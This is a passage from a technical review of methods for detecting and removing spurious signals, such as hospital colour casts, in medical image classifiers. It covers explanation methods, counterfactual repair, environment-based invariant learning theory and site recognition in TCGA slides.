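As a rule of thumb, they count an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the tag, with the known-signal results for blur in the last column.

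| Task and method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal model against ideal map | Known signal (blur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Hand: SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Hand: integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Hand: guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Knee: gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
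| Knee: SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Knee: integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Knee: guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Dogs: gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Dogs: SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Dogs: integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Dogs: guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

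The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for a normal model (0.76) than for a spurious model (0.71). A bright patch over a tag is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the tag.

For blur, every known-signal score was 0.35 or lower, so the maps largely failed even with the blur present in the image. But another table in the paper lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur models trained on hands, under a heading the paper doesn't define. For the tag, the scores under that heading are close to the known-signal scores, so both tables may report the same measure. If they do, the two sets of blur results conflict.

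Concept scores detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when Adebayo and colleagues tested for each by name. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. They also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by segmenting images, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

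The influence rankings did better on blur. For all three signals, when the model was spurious and the test image carried the signal, more of the top-ranked training images carried it too. This helps only someone who picks such a test image and knows to count the training images that carry the signal. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of top images from the test image's own class. That share also rose when the model was spurious, so the check could make a faulty model look more trustworthy.

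### Do the cause-for-concern numbers support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps do not show that an unknown signal is present, citing the cause-for-concern measure as evidence. For three of the four methods, however, the values for the tag lie between 0.32 and 0.42, and most of that range is weak similarity on their own scale. Taken at face value, this counts against their conclusion, because it means the maps from spurious and normal models looked quite different, even for clean images.

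The difference might still be useless as a warning, because two normal models trained from different random settings might also produce maps with a similarity of 0.35. The researchers trained five models of each kind, so they could have measured this baseline, but their tables don't include it. In practice, a user also has no sound copy of the model to compare with.

The blur results also cast doubt on the cause-for-concern measure, which was lower for blur than for the tag in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and method. If the measure tracked how easily a person would notice a fault, these values would mean that blur is easier to notice than the tag, which is hard to believe.

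Their study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, provides more direct evidence. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores or influential training images, while a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned a random half of the participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

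| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the spurious model without a warning, and only the participants who saw concept scores rejected it when warned. The explanations may have helped a little even without a warning, since participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, one point below the normal model, while the control group rated both at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people would probably need more than mild doubt to withdraw a model.

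### Information that people do not extract

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contain evidence of the fault even if people overlook it. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which had to classify each explanation by whether it came from a spurious model. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from models it had not seen before, so 0.5 means guessing.

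For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30. One of their signals was faint random noise over every pixel, which is closer to a stain or scanner trace than a tag is. They used two collections of simple computer-made shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and one method from each family. With the noise signal, the results were:

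| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.717 | 0.987 |
| Influential images | 0.795 | 0.703 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.744 | 0.569 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was right 98.4% of the time even when the heatmap came from a noise-free image from an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues report that such heatmaps show nothing obvious that a person could use.

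They also tested the earlier measures with artificial heatmaps, including an ideal set that marked exactly what each model relied on and a random set of pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal set and 0.996 for the random set, while their own score was 0.823 and 0.512, respectively. In this setting, the cause-for-concern measure therefore barely distinguished perfect explanations from noise, which is another reason to give it little weight.

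However, the second classifier had an advantage that an ordinary user lacks. It learned from 140 models already labeled as spurious or normal, and the spurious ones all had the same planted signal. To repeat this for a tissue model, a researcher would have to guess the signal, add it to images and train many faulty models. The classifier may also have detected some other effect of training on altered images, since the normal models were trained on clean ones. Even a perfect score would only show that a model has the fault, without describing the signal.

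### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) tries to avoid the need to know the signal in advance. It computes an attribution map for every image and measures how similar each pair of maps is, for instance with

s = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²),

where h₁ and h₂ are the two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It treats the maps as points in a network with these similarities as links, reduces each point to a few coordinates, and looks for clusters. A person then inspects the images in each cluster and tries to work out what they have in common.

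SpRAy can handle some signals that ordinary heatmaps cannot, because it can use attributions from deeper layers, where two properties of the same pixels may be separate. A cluster can also be useful without a name. If one cluster consisted of tiles from hospital A, researchers could use it in place of a hospital record.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on data where the true groups were known. It recovered them almost perfectly on synthetic images with a bright or dark background as the shortcut. On Camelyon17, with 98% of each class from one hospital, they could not obtain usable groups for the healthy tiles. A few tiles from hospital A had a black bar across part of the image, and by chance all of these were healthy. SpRAy grouped the tiles by the bar, which stood out more than the colour cast.

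They also made an asymmetric version of Camelyon17, in which the healthy tiles came equally from both hospitals but 98% of the cancerous ones came from a single hospital. SpRAy's two groups of healthy tiles matched the hospitals 71.3% and 64.5% of the time, or about 67% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining the model's last layer on equal numbers from each group, using SpRAy's labels, still raised its accuracy averaged over the four groups from 75.4% to 77.5%. Using the true hospital labels raised it to 81.8%.

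Similar problems arose with photographs of faces. In a collection where hair colour correlated with gender, SpRAy often grouped the photographs by background colour instead. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers tried many settings and drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who did not already know the signal could have done the same. The rare groups had only ten images each, which may explain some of the failure, but a real collection can easily be as unbalanced.

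### Pictures that change

The remaining methods vary a signal so that a viewer can compare the resulting images side by side. A *variational autoencoder* is a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) used lists of 10 or 32 numbers and trained the network to encourage each number to represent a separate property. They ranked the numbers by how strongly each differed between classes. They then applied *latent traversal* to the highest-ranked numbers, varying one at a time across its full range, holding the others fixed and displaying the rebuilt images.

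In each of six collections, the number that represented a shortcut was among the top three. In a collection of photographs of good and bad lemons, the traversal showed that the bad ones tended to be close-ups, which nobody had reported before. Zoom is a property of the whole image, so a heatmap cannot express it directly. On faces, heatmaps highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, but none made it obvious that gender was the shortcut.

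Still, a person could name every shortcut that Müller and colleagues found. They argue that a human has to judge which correlations are valid, because the data alone do not establish this. That person also has to recognise the change in the image. An image rebuilt from 32 numbers loses fine detail, so a trace such as compression would probably disappear. The method can also mix properties, as in chest X-rays, where the patient's position changed along with the appearance of the lungs. Separating such properties without further assumptions is impossible in general. Because the method examines only the dataset, it can find a shortcut without showing that any model relies on it.

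Counterfactual images start from a particular classifier. Bender and colleagues use Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which first trains a copy of the classifier that responds more smoothly to small changes. The method then alters the image step by step towards the other class, using an image generator to keep the result realistic. It is designed to change one property at a time, and when producing several counterfactuals, it blocks changes it has already used.

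A counterfactual method that removes imperceptible changes to keep its pictures readable may also remove the non-semantic signal that the model relies on. Delzer and Bender argue that a good counterfactual must contain a change that people can notice and understand. They treat an imperceptible change that flips the prediction as an adversarial example, which in their view provides no information about the concepts the model relies on. But experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed that such changes can contain patterns that genuinely predict the label.

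### Follicles, tumours and the teacher

Bender and colleagues used these counterfactuals to repair models, in a method called *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD). For each training image, CFKD produces a version that the model assigns to the other class. A teacher then decides whether the class has really changed. If a healthy tile has only become more purple, the teacher labels it healthy, and CFKD adds the altered tile to the training set with that label. Retraining on many such images weakens the link between the colour and the diagnosis.

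One of their collections contains 1,507 microscope images of rat ovarian follicles, which they sorted by stage of growth. The correct criterion is the arrangement of the granulosa cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. A rule based on size alone would be right for 1,235 images (82%). The counterfactuals changed the size of the follicle before the repair and the inner granulosa cells afterwards. Average accuracy over the four combinations of size and stage rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, although Delzer and Bender later gave the starting figure as 72.5%.

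The counterfactuals exposed a shortcut that anyone can see and name. The researchers had already noticed the link with size in preliminary analyses, so they did not need the counterfactuals to discover it. Size also accompanies growth in living animals, so the correlation may hold in many places where the model would be used. But the collection was meant for toxicity testing, where the correlation could still mislead if a chemical changed the size of follicles without changing their stage.

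On Camelyon17, with the strong link between hospital and diagnosis, CFKD raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. A rival method reached 81.3%, but it was given perfect group labels, which it used to find the concept direction for the hospital and penalise the model's sensitivity to it. CFKD's improvement was uneven across groups. In Delzer and Bender's results, it raised accuracy in the worst group from 9.2% to 45.9%, while the rival reached 68.7%.

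The teacher in this experiment was an *oracle*, a second model that the researchers had trained on a larger set without the artificial correlation, rather than a pathologist. Delzer and Bender describe that set as having equal numbers of every combination of hospital and diagnosis, and assembling it requires knowing which hospital each tile came from. Training the teacher therefore relied on hospital records, even though CFKD itself takes no group labels. Bender and colleagues think their method was at a disadvantage because its rivals had perfect labels, but the oracle had learned from data that the rivals never received.

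In principle, a pathologist could replace the oracle without consulting any hospital record, because they would only have to judge whether the altered tile shows a tumour. The researchers tried a human teacher only on synthetic squares, where it worked. This does not show whether pathologists could reliably judge thousands of generated tissue images.

CFKD also helped on other collections when the researchers had planted no correlation, so some of its benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge of the task in general. The rise in accuracy therefore does not measure how much hospital signal the method removed. The result also depended heavily on how the counterfactuals were made. Replacing Smooth Counterfactual Explorer with each of three other methods gave accuracies of 48.4%, 50.8% and 55.3% on Camelyon17, none better than the original model's.

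Delzer and Bender called the Camelyon17 signal a colour cast, but the name came from the records: they could see the cast in sample images they had sorted by hospital. They then recognised it in some of the counterfactuals.

On the asymmetric version, that recognition was not enough to explain what went wrong. CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Some counterfactuals changed the structure of the cells and others mainly the colour. Some changes were almost invisible, and the difference images showed changes concentrated between cells. Delzer and Bender could not tell whether the counterfactuals were faulty or what their correct labels would be. Much of the signal is plausibly colour, but these counterfactuals don't establish that the network relied on colour alone.

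### Sparse features in pathology models

More recent work tries to split a model's internal vector into parts that people can interpret one at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* converts the vector z into a longer list h, in which most entries are zero for any one image, and then rebuilds z from h. In the version that Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, applied to prostate tissue, 768 numbers became 3,840. Training minimised

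‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where ẑ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding and the second penalises large or numerous entries in h, with λ setting the balance. The hope is that each entry, or *feature*, will respond to a single thing.

Much of the work on explanation methods looks for biology. *SCALE* (2026) treats each of 12,288 features as a candidate concept of tissue form, and *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) tests whether a model has a unit for a type of cell. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether features match describable concepts, and finds structure that follows anatomy. Counterfactual work has a similar emphasis, as in MoPaDi, an earlier tool that *CPathOGen* (2026) describes as editing the form of the tissue towards a target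 prediction. A method that looks for biology could give a feature that responds to a scanner a biological name, or no name.

Some studies name technical signals, but the clear examples are visible to people. In ProtoMIL, a system described by Witte and colleagues, experts identified features for ink and staining artefacts and switched them off.

Witte and colleagues wanted to find technical features without relying on an expert to spot them. They used 8,141 pairs of aligned images, each pair showing the same piece of tissue under two acquisition protocols. The biology was the same within each pair, so a feature that consistently differed between the two images was probably technical. They trained a linear classifier to tell the protocols apart, set the features with the largest weights to zero, and trained a second classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. Removing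 these features improved predictions on images from other protocols. However, the method only partly separated technical features from biological ones, and the best number of features to remove depended on the test images.

This procedure can remove a technical signal that has no name, but it needs a record of which protocol produced each image. To interpret a feature, the researchers display the tissue spots that activate it most strongly, and a viewer still has to work out what those spots have in common.

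## Why images and labels alone do not show which signal is spurious

Witte and colleagues needed to know which protocol had produced each image. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that some outside information of this kind is necessary. Without it, even unlimited correctly labelled images are not enough to determine which of two predictive features is spurious.

An *environment* is the part of a dataset collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital. A *stable* feature, which Lin and colleagues call invariant, has the same relation to the label in every environment, and a spurious one does not.

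### Two processes, one table

In a simple example, each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 in red or green, and the shape, colour and label are each coded as 0 or 1. The label is noisy, so neither feature matches it every time.

The first process picks the shape by a fair coin toss, then sets the label to match it with probability 0.75. Finally, it sets the colour to match the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. When the environments are the same size, colour matches the label 85% of the time overall. Shape is the stable feature because it matches the label 75% of the time in both environments.

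The second process starts with the colour. The label copies the colour with probability 0.85, and the shape copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other (0.75 on average), so colour is now the stable feature.

In both processes, shape and colour err independently of each other. The share of images in which both match the label is therefore 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 either way, and the other three shares agree too. The processes differ only within the environments:

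| Share of images | Pooled (either process) | Shape stable, env. 1 | Shape stable, env. 2 | Colour stable, env. 1 | Colour stable, env. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the label | 0.6375 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| Only shape matches | 0.1125 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Only colour matches | 0.2125 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 |
| Neither matches | 0.0375 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
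| *Shape matches, total* | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.80** | **0.70** |
| *Colour matches, total* | 0.85 | **0.80** | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The pooled column alone does not show which process produced it, and collecting more images only measures the same four numbers more precisely. Anyone who also knows the environments can see which match rate changes between them.

Following the colour is the most accurate rule for the pooled data, and it is right 85% of the time. If the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in a new environment, this rule's accuracy falls to 10% under the first process but stays at 85% under the second.

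Lin and colleagues built both versions as image collections and tested four training methods in such an environment. *Learning from failure* (LfF) gives extra weight to images that an initial, shortcut-prone model gets wrong. *Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL) uses an initial model to divide the images into inferred environments. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) needs the true environments and looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in all of them. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

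| Method | Knows the environments? | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Each method that was not given the environments did well on one collection and badly on the other. EIIL's preference for shape produced both its 67.2% and its 17.8%, so the higher score alone is not evidence that the method succeeded.

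### What the theorem claims

The general result covers any number of features. Let X_v be the stable features, X_s the spurious ones and Y the label, and let P(X, Y) be the joint distribution of images and labels pooled over several environments. Then there is another pair of feature sets, X′_v and X′_s, such that

X′_v ≠ X_v and X′_v ∩ X_s ≠ ∅,

and a process in which X′_v is stable and X′_s is spurious generates exactly the same P(X, Y). In other words, some other process would have produced the same images and labels, and in that process at least one of the spurious features is stable.

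With one stable and one spurious feature, the proof rests on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in either order:

P(X_v) · P(Y | X_v) · P(X_s | Y, X_v) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s).

The left side describes a process that starts with the stable feature, and the right side describes one that starts with the spurious feature. The proof doesn't divide the second process into environments, but that is easy to do. For example, a match rate of 75% is the average of 80% and 70%, and any rate strictly between 0% and 100% can be split the same way.

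The theorem does not imply that the two processes are equally plausible. A pathologist who knows that a pink cast is not a sign of health can rule one out, but that knowledge comes from outside the data, as does the human judgement that explanation methods need.

The theorem also does not concern whether a model relies on a signal. A researcher can test for reliance on colour by recolouring digits, without any record of environments, but cannot tell from the images and labels alone whether that reliance will do harm.

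### What a record must do

True environments are often unavailable, but other records may exist, such as a date or a location. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, takes such a record Z and learns a function ρ(Z) that sorts the images into K environments. It then chooses features Φ and a classifier ω to minimise

R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ)],

where R is the error on all the images, Rₖ is the error in environment k, and ωₖ is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier would improve on the shared one. ZIN picks the split that makes this penalty as large as possible, and then the features that keep the total small.

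The size of the penalty depends on *conditional entropy*, H(Y | X), which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known, measured here in bits. In the first digit process, knowing colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty in the pooled data. Knowing the environment as well reduces this to 0.595 bits, the average of 0.722 in one environment and 0.469 in the other. Knowing shape leaves 0.811 bits with or without the environment, so only colour incurs a penalty. The difference for colour is only 0.014 bits, so λ has to be large for the penalty to outweigh colour's better accuracy.

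A record must meet two conditions for this to work:

1. The record adds nothing about the label once the stable features are known: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every split ρ that it allows.
2. Every spurious feature varies across some split that the record allows: for each one, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) greater than a fixed positive amount.

If the first condition fails, some split makes a stable feature look unstable, and ZIN penalises and discards it. If the second fails, a spurious feature has the same relation to the label in every split. ZIN keeps that feature because it improves the predictions and incurs no penalty.

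Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient under some further assumptions. One is that adding a second feature cannot make a spurious feature's penalty disappear. Their proofs cover choosing among given features and linear mixtures of them, but not deep networks that learn their own features from pixels, which is the usual case in image work.

They also deliberately violated each condition. In artificial data spread over a map, the stable feature predicted the label correctly 80% of the time, and the spurious feature's link with the label changed from south to north but not from west to east. With the full map position as the record, accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.3%. Using only the west–east coordinate violates the second condition, and accuracy fell to 16.8%, about the same as the 16.6% from ordinary training.

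### Splits made from the images and labels

If the split is computed from the data instead of taken from a record, even stable features can incur a penalty. The extreme case is a split by label, with all cancers in one group and all healthy tissue in the other. A separate classifier for each group is then always right without looking at the tissue. The shared classifier still makes mistakes, so it is penalized even when it uses the stable features. The same problem can affect any method that may assign each training example to an environment individually, such as EIIL, because the assignment can encode the label.

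A split computed from the images alone has a similar problem. In the first digit process, where shape is stable, suppose one group contains the images whose shape and colour agree and the other contains the rest. Shape matches the label in 0.6375/0.675 = 94% of the first group and 0.1125/0.325 = 35% of the second. Shape now looks unstable because the split depends on colour, which is correlated with the label. In Lin and colleagues' map experiment, worst-case accuracy was 26.0% when ZIN computed its split from the input features and 58.9% when it used the features and the label.

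Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, found an exception. If part of the image is unrelated to the label but related to how the spurious feature behaves, such as a frame around each digit that differs between the two environments, that part can serve as the record. Their proof assumes *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, and never because two influences happen to cancel. Under that assumption, anything independent of the label also meets the first condition.

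The exception is narrow. The agree-or-disagree split above is also independent of the label, since shape and colour agree in 67.5% of images with either label, yet it badly violates the first condition. Tan and colleagues' proof excludes such cases because it selects existing features and does not combine them. But the image version of their method uses a network to extract the label-independent part, and a network can combine features. A hospital's traces would not qualify anyway if they act as a shortcut, because they would then have to be linked to the diagnosis.

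### Partial records in practice

Lin and colleagues tested partial metadata on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with annotated attributes. They selected training images so that most of the women were smiling and most of the men were not, and trained models to recognise smiles. They withheld gender from ZIN but provided up to seven other attributes: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes, and chubby.

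| Method | Record supplied | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 47.6 |
| ZIN | one attribute | 47.6 |
| ZIN | four attributes | 63.5 |
| ZIN | seven attributes | 67.3 |
| IRM | true split by gender | 75.0 |

Using one attribute gave no improvement, while using seven closed about 70% of the gap between ordinary training and IRM. None of the seven is gender, but several probably differ in frequency between men and women, so together they could stand in for it. How much a partial record helps therefore depends on whether it is related to the missing attribute. "High cheekbones" also probably breaks the first condition to some extent, because a smile lifts the cheeks.

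Tan and colleagues' image version reached 60.3% on the same task with no attributes. Their other version, which selects from a pretrained network's outputs, reached 45.7%, below ordinary training.

In a second task, the record carried information about the label. Models classified land cover, such as grassland, from satellite measurements. They trained on places outside Africa and were tested on places in Africa, where ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as its record, and 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a breach of the first condition, because climate helps to predict what grows in a place. Location surely does too, so the two records differ only in degree. Climate variables still helped ZIN, but giving them to an ordinary model as extra inputs raised accuracy slightly in familiar regions and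 lowered it to 54.8% in Africa.

How a record should be used also depends on the method. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts from a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than for the other. Balancing the data by sex had not helped. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease and were not equally common in men and women. Alloula and colleagues recreated this kind of shortcut in three image datasets and one text dataset, where it agreed with the label for 95% of one group and 80% of the other. They applied four standard corrections, all of which need the examples sorted into groups.

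When they grouped by the equivalent of sex, the corrections did worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by both the shortcut and the label generally helped. The "sex" record seems to meet both of Lin and colleagues' conditions, because the shortcut's link with the label varies between its groups and the label itself does not. But two of the corrections only change how much each group counts. If the link is 95% in one group and 80% in the other, no weighting can bring it below 80%. A method that compares the groups, as ZIN does, could in principle have used the same record.

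### A hospital label as the record

Lin and colleagues did not test tissue slides, so we can only infer what their conditions imply for a hospital label.

The first condition can fail because disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose a cell pattern appears in 80% of tumour tiles and 10% of normal tiles at every hospital. A tile with the pattern is tumour 89% of the time at a hospital where half the tiles are tumour, but 47% of the time where a tenth are. The pattern is a valid sign of cancer at both hospitals, but ZIN would penalise it. Weighting the tiles so that each hospital has equal shares of tumour and normal tissue would remove this difference if the disease looks the same at both.

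The second condition fails for anything the hospitals have in common. If every hospital in a collection stained suspicious specimens for longer, tumour tiles would be darker everywhere. Darkness would then have the same relation to the diagnosis at each hospital, so splitting the data by hospital could not reveal that the signal is spurious. A model that relied on darkness would fail at any hospital that stained all its specimens alike.

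A less obvious failure involves the site signature itself. In Delzer and Bender's data, hospital A has no purple tiles, so 98% of purple tiles are cancerous both in hospital B and in the whole collection. If a tile's colour cast identifies its hospital, the hospital label adds no information and the penalty is zero. The hospital here corresponds to the colour of the digits, not to the environment. This case is realistic, because Howard and colleagues found that models can identify a slide's hospital very reliably.

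Splitting by hospital can still expose a feature that accompanies different diagnoses at different hospitals, such as dark staining that occurs with tumours at one and with normal tissue at another. For the signature, researchers can instead use the hospital label to weight or select tiles so that each hospital contributes both diagnoses in equal numbers. The cast then no longer predicts the diagnosis. This requires enough tiles of the rare combinations of hospital and diagnosis, and Delzer and Bender's training set had few.

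### How different the environments must be

Adding hospitals helps only if they differ in the right ways. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this condition in a simplified model where all relations are linear and all noise is Gaussian. An image has d feature dimensions, k stable and d − k spurious. In environment e, such as a hospital, the spurious features equal μₑ·Y plus noise, where Y is the label and the vector μₑ describes how strongly each spurious feature follows it.

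If μₑ is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features. Otherwise, what matters is the set of differences between environments, which Zhou and colleagues collect in the matrix

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ,

summed over all pairs of environments. The *rank* of F is the number of independent directions in which the environments differ. If it equals d − k, the stable features are identifiable, apart from rare coincidences in which effects cancel exactly.

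Two spurious features, such as darkness and blur, can have a sum that looks stable. Tumour tiles at one hospital might be one unit darker than normal tiles and equally sharp, while those at a second hospital are one unit blurrier and equally dark. Neither difference appears at both hospitals, but the sum of darkness and blur is one unit higher in tumour tiles at both. Two hospitals provide only one difference, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. A third hospital, where tumour tiles are neither darker nor blurrier, would show that the sum is not stable. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) includes a small simulation with the same structure, in which two sets of features qualified as stable in two environments and a third environment eliminated one of them.

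In general, the rank condition needs at least d − k + 1 environments, so Camelyon17's five hospitals could cover at most four spurious directions. The many steps of slide preparation could easily produce more. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and fewer environments can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

Small differences between environments also raise the number of images needed. When the environments differ in every spurious direction, the critical number per environment is proportional to

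k(d − k) / (|E|·γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments and γ measures how far apart they are. Halving γ quadruples the requirement. In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. A tenfold increase in sample size, tested separately, raised it from 70% to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data are sufficient to determine the answer, but no fast algorithm can find it if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, and the researchers do not claim that real image collections resemble them.

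### Assuming that shortcuts are learned first

Many researchers work without records and instead assume something about shortcuts, most often that networks learn them sooner than the real task. This assumption often works. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that trains two networks, each on half of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an image from the other half, the method tends to replace that image's label with the mistaken one. This pushes both networks further towards whatever is easy to learn. After training, the images that either network gets wrong, judged by their original labels, form one environment, and the rest form the other.

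On four standard datasets, two of images and two of text, a model trained with these environments averaged 80.4% accuracy in the worst group. The average was 80.6% with environments annotated by people and 67.3% with no environments. Some earlier methods that seemed to need no records had used an annotated validation set to choose their settings. Without that set, the average for one such method, *just train twice*, fell from 76.2% to 58.9%.

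Pezeshki and colleagues accept that this does not contradict the theorem. The assumption provides the missing information, and it happens to be true of these collections, where people had already identified a simple feature as the spurious one. To show what happens when the assumption is false, they tested four versions of the coloured digits, all with colour as the easier feature to learn.

| Stable feature | Better predictor in the pooled data | Ordinary training | XRM | Stable feature alone |
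|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | colour | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Colour | colour | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Shape | shape | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Colour | shape | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The first two rows have identical pooled data, and so do the last two. XRM helped whenever the harder feature was stable and hurt performance whenever the easier feature was stable.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for when the shortcut comes first, again in a simplified model:

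β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the real feature, and α is the share of training images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.98, as in Delzer and Bender's data, the shortcut needs to be only slightly stronger than the real feature. At α = 0.6 it must be five times as strong. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) makes a similar requirement explicit under the name "strong spurious assumption", on the grounds that a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is the stronger one.

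Fazla and Hashemi treat both strengths as unknown, so nobody can check the inequality in advance for an unidentified signal. A strong colour cast probably satisfies it, but a faint compression or scanner trace that is weakly linked to an easily recognised tumour may well not. In that case, a method like XRM could mistake the tumour for the shortcut and train the model to depend on the trace.

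## What a hospital label reveals about a slide

The hospital is the one fact about a slide's history that both TCGA and Camelyon17 record throughout. It identifies where the tissue came from, but not how the hospital prepared it or how that preparation affected the image. Even the origin can be uncertain. TCGA's source sites include laboratories and biobanks as well as hospitals, and some appear under several names. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) found these repeated names when they grouped 8,579 slides by institution. They counted 141 institutions but suspected that a few were duplicates.

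### Recognising the source

Howard and colleagues used TCGA's site codes to measure how recognisable each source is in slides from more than 3,000 patients with breast, colorectal, kidney, or head and neck cancer, or one of two types of lung cancer. A pathologist outlined the tumour on each slide so that ink and other marks outside it would not affect the results. The researchers cut the outlined areas into tiles about 0.3 millimetres wide and trained a network for each cancer to identify the source.

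They tested these networks by *cross-validation*, dividing the slides of each cancer into three groups (*folds*) with every hospital represented equally in each. They trained a network on two folds and tested it on the third, repeating this until each fold had been the test set once. The average AUROC for distinguishing each hospital from all the others ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer.

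Hospitals also treat different patients, so the researchers trained another network to identify the source from clinical characteristics such as age, ancestry and tumour stage. Its AUROC averaged 0.623. For squamous lung cancer it was 0.511, little better than guessing, while the network given images of the same cancer reached 0.964. The image networks must have used information that those clinical records do not contain.

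Later studies confirm that the sources are easy to recognise. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, identified the source of colon and stomach cancer slides with AUROCs above 0.95 using each of three pretrained networks. Dehkharghanian and colleagues gave a small classifier the vectors from a network trained only on everyday photographs, and it identified the source 70% of the time among the 24 largest contributors. Accuracy rose to 86% with a network of the same design trained to classify cancers in TCGA.

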